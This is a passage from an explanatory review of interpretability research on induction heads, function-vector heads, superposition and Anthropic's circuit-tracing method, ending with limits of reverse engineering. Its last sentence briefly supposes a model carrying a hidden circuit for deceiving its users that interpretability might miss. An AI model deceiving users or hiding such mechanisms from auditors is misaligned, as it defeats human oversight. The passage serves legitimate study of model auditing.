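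Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of this advantage in the first ten tokens. After that, the loss falls by roughly the same amount in models of every size. Olsson and colleagues suspect that this reduction is harder for a large model to achieve, because it starts from a lower loss and has already made the easy improvements. Different mechanisms could therefore produce the same score, both in different models and at different points in training. For this reason, they consider the case for induction heads stronger during the phase change than at the end of training.

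The score also doesn't count any improvement before the 50th token, where large models differ most from small ones. Even if induction heads accounted for all of the 0.4 nats, they might not explain why large models are better at using a short prompt.

### The replications published with the paper

Two outside researchers contributed replications, which examine induction heads but do not test how much in-context learning the heads produce. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads reliably appeared in Redwood's two-layer attention-only models, usually with previous-token heads in the first layer.

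Redwood replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. A recovery of 100% would mean the idealised version worked as well as the original. An idealised head that always attends to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, a rule that attends to the first token of the text and to exact matches for the current token recovered about 65%. Requiring the two most recent tokens to match, where possible, added another 10%.

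These figures are higher than the 35% that the simple account recovered in Redwood's later test, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. A likely reason is that the earlier test changed only where a head attends, while the later one also replaced the information flowing through every path that should not matter under that account.

Tom Lieberum used the behavioural definition to find candidate induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly in the middle layers or later. He gave the models the opening of *Harry Potter* with the first paragraph repeated. In one head of the largest GPT-2 model and one head of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, almost every token in the repetition attended to the token that had followed it the first time. In separate experiments on synthetic data, he found that models easily learn induction even with a context window of only four tokens. He suspected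 that whether induction heads form depends mainly on how useful induction is for the training data.

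## What later research confirmed, corrected and reused

Since 2022, researchers have tested the induction-head hypothesis in many models that Anthropic did not train. They found that in models of up to 20 billion parameters, induction heads matter for copying and for recognising patterns. But when a model has to learn a new task from a few examples, other attention heads often matter more.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

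Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, looked for the cause of the phase change in a two-layer model without MLP layers. Each input contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label the model had to give. The labels changed at random between inputs, so memorising them did not help.

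At first the model guessed between the two labels it had just seen and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100% as induction heads formed. The researchers also trained models with some steps of the mechanism fixed in their finished form from the start. They concluded that three parts have to develop: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. When the model had only one part to learn, copying improved smoothly and matching almost smoothly. The abrupt rise returned when the parts had to develop together.

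Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is the product of three quantities. Suppose each should reach 1, and training reduces half the squared error. If all three start at 0.1, the slope of the error for any one of them is about 0.01 in size. If one is at 0.1 and the other two are already at 1, its slope is 0.9. Each part therefore improves very slowly until the others are partly in place.

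The same experiments exposed a weakness in removing one head at a time, as Olsson and colleagues had done. Removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other head lowered it by almost nothing. Yet the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the other seven together. A researcher who saw only the single removals might conclude that no head was important.

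*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similar redundancy in ordinary language models. Five known induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the benefit from copying, while a larger group of heads, which the researchers identified from the weights alone, accounted for virtually all of it. Redundancy might also explain a mixed result in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), where removing the top induction head had a clear effect in three small models but a weak one in the GPT-2 family. Removing the whole MLP layer at the same depth did at least as much damage, but an MLP layer is a much larger component than a single head.

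### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama) or 3% with average values. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

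In one task, the model gets ten labeled four-letter sequences. The label is "Foo" if a pair of letters repeats, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. The model then has to label another sequence, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Intervention | Llama-3-8B accuracy | InternLM2-20B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove 1% of heads at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |
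| Remove top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Remove 3% of heads at random | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Remove top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Block only the induction attention in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

For the last row, the researchers kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This caused most of the damage of full removal in Llama and considerably more in InternLM, which suggests that the heads' usefulness here depends on where they attend.

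Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When Llama judged whether sentences were subjective, removing the 1% of its heads with the highest induction scores cut that improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Hate-speech detection was an exception.

Smaller models can depend completely on induction heads. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse but stayed above chance.

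### Heads that represent the task

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads whose outputs carry a representation of the task. Researchers can average these outputs over many prompts that ask for antonyms, add the average to the model's activations as it processes a prompt with no examples, and get antonyms from the model.

Yin and Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The more this raised the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head's score.

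They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more, especially in larger models. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

The two kinds of head are hard to separate cleanly. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, but the leading function-vector heads scored higher on induction than roughly 90 to 95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test but left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did little more harm than removing heads at random.

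This may explain much of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova saw, since they did not spare function-vector heads. Their experiment blocking the induction attention does not rule this out, because the tokens they blocked included the answers in the examples, which function-vector heads attend to most strongly. The tasks could also explain some of the difference. "Foo" and "Bar" are always somewhere in the prompt, so a head that finds a similar example and copies its label can do well, but it cannot name the capital of a country that the examples don't mention.

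Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, identified some function-vector heads that work against the correct answer. In three Pythia models (a family of open models built for research) and two kinds of rule-learning task, removing these heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one case, removing the helpful heads lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the harmful ones raised it by 0.29. Removing both changed almost nothing, so a group of heads can seem irrelevant because its members' effects cancel out.

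### Loss late in a text and accuracy after a few examples

Yin and Steinhardt attribute their different conclusion from Olsson and colleagues mainly to the choice of measure. In their models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed in larger models. For accuracy, removing function-vector heads had the larger effect.

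As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. Removing one group of heads adds 0.3 nats at both positions, which makes the model much worse but leaves the difference at 0.4. Removing another group adds only 0.05 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500. This does less damage at both positions, but the difference falls to 0.25, so the second group looks more important.

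Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, observed something like this in a conventional 3-billion-parameter model. Removing 9% of the heads raised the loss more when they were function-vector heads than when they were induction heads, even late in the text. But the increase from removing induction heads grew with position, while the increase from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off. Induction heads therefore had the larger effect on the token-loss difference.

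They also tested two models that reuse layers, either by copying them during training or by running the same layers twice. These models depended more on induction heads, both for accuracy and for loss late in the text. The importance of induction heads therefore depends partly on how engineers build the model.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the link by changing the training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated two-token sequence. These were 31.7% of all tokens, and excluding them removed much of the incentive to copy. That model ended up with one head that scored above 80% on prefix matching, while the ordinary model had 12. Its accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower. Excluding the same number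 of tokens at random barely affected copying in the first 5,000 training steps.

The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a capital city. The model with little copying averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary one averaged 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded such examples, the model with little copying averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary one.

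Only the ordinary model showed the abrupt rise in token-loss difference. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that copying could not predict, the rise disappeared in that model too. This is strong evidence that the abrupt change Olsson and colleagues measured was mostly an improvement in copying.

It also weakens a conjecture by Yin and Steinhardt. They had seen many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, and never the reverse, and suggested that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. But function-vector heads developed even in the model with little copying. That model could still copy to some extent, though, and the accuracies are low. The main comparison uses a single training run of each kind, though two further pairs of runs showed similar trends.

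Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy after a few examples, as Yin and Steinhardt did, but reached a different conclusion, so the choice of measure does not explain everything. The overlap between the two kinds of head and the choice of tasks are more likely reasons for their disagreement.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues had proposed that the heads that copy literally might also match and copy more loosely, as their translation head seemed to do. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that mostly separate heads do these two jobs. They studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", whose tokens are "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" is probably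 copying the whole word.

These "concept induction heads" attend to the last token of a word, where models tend to store its meaning. Removing them from Llama-2-7B made it worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but left literal copying intact. After ordinary induction heads were removed instead, the model could still translate but could no longer copy nonsense. With 32 of those ordinary heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it had been asked to copy exactly. The results were less clear for Pythia.

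Concept induction heads and function-vector heads also seem to have different roles in translation. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". Transferring the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

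Several of these studies, including some that dispute the 2022 paper's broader hypothesis, identify induction heads with a version of that paper's test on repeated random tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses the test on models with a built-in component for copying, which had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size (1.7 billion parameters). Induction heads also remain a textbook example, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes a case study on them.

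### From neurons to features

The 2021 framework could explain little about MLP layers because few of their neurons had a role that researchers could understand. One explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses the same neuron for many concepts.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first is active, with strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring negative values recovers the right concept. If the first two are active, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which identifies the right concepts but at half their strength. If all three are active at that strength, they cancel out, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are active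 at once.

Researchers use this sparsity to undo the mixing. They train a second network to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, penalising it for using many features at a time. The second network can learn far more features than the model has neurons, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that impressed Joseph came from this line of work.

### Tracing circuits with fixed attention

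Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined such features with the fixed attention patterns of the 2021 paper, which they credit. Olah and three other authors of that paper took part, but Joseph is not among the authors. Their method explains a model's output on one prompt at a time:

1. Train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and in every later layer.
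2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the scale factors from normalisation.
3. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder's features, keep the recorded values fixed, and add a correction for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The output for this prompt is now identical to the original.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is the feature's activation multiplied by a weight that sums all the direct paths between the two, through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. An activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6.
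5. Keep only the most influential features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20%.
6. Strengthen or weaken features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

An 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" leading to features for saying D, A and G in the right places. "National" contributes very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph cannot show because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

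This omission is serious for a mechanism like induction. The graph could show that a head copied information from B to the output, but not that it chose B because an earlier A matched the current token. The correction in step 3 hides a second gap. Without that correction, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same next token as the original model in only 50% of cases, although the researchers had excluded the easiest predictions from this test.

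Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the QK circuit four months later. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the dot product that gives an attention score splits into one term for each pair of features, and researchers can look for the pairs that contribute most. In an induction head, one would expect a feature for the current token, A, to pair with a feature meaning "the previous token was A". The number of terms grows quickly, and with 100 active features at each of two positions, one head's score has 10,000 terms. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, instead split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components.

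Anthropic also applied circuit tracing to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the software developer Simon Willison highlights the paper's finding that the same prompt in three languages activates similar circuits. Anthropic then released its tools and used them on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Decode and Google DeepMind worked with Anthropic to replicate and extend the method.

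### How far reverse engineering can go

By 2025, Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers, had come to doubt that researchers would ever completely reverse-engineer a large model. In an essay on Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Nanda and Tom McGrath compare AI models to living organisms, whose mechanisms also emerge without anyone programming them. The older comparison with a compiled program implies that there is source code to recover. Biologists don't expect to find source code in a cell, and they have learned a great deal about cells without completely explaining one.

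Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and another co-author, argued in 2025 that interpretability research is urgent because, in Anthropic's summary, understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. His argument gives a reason to want the research to succeed, but it does not resolve doubts about whether complete reverse engineering is possible.

Many uses don't require a complete account of the model. A researcher can test whether a feature affects a behaviour by changing the feature, even if most of the model remains unexplained. Showing that a model has no circuit for deceiving its users is much harder, because such a circuit could be in the part that nobody has explained.
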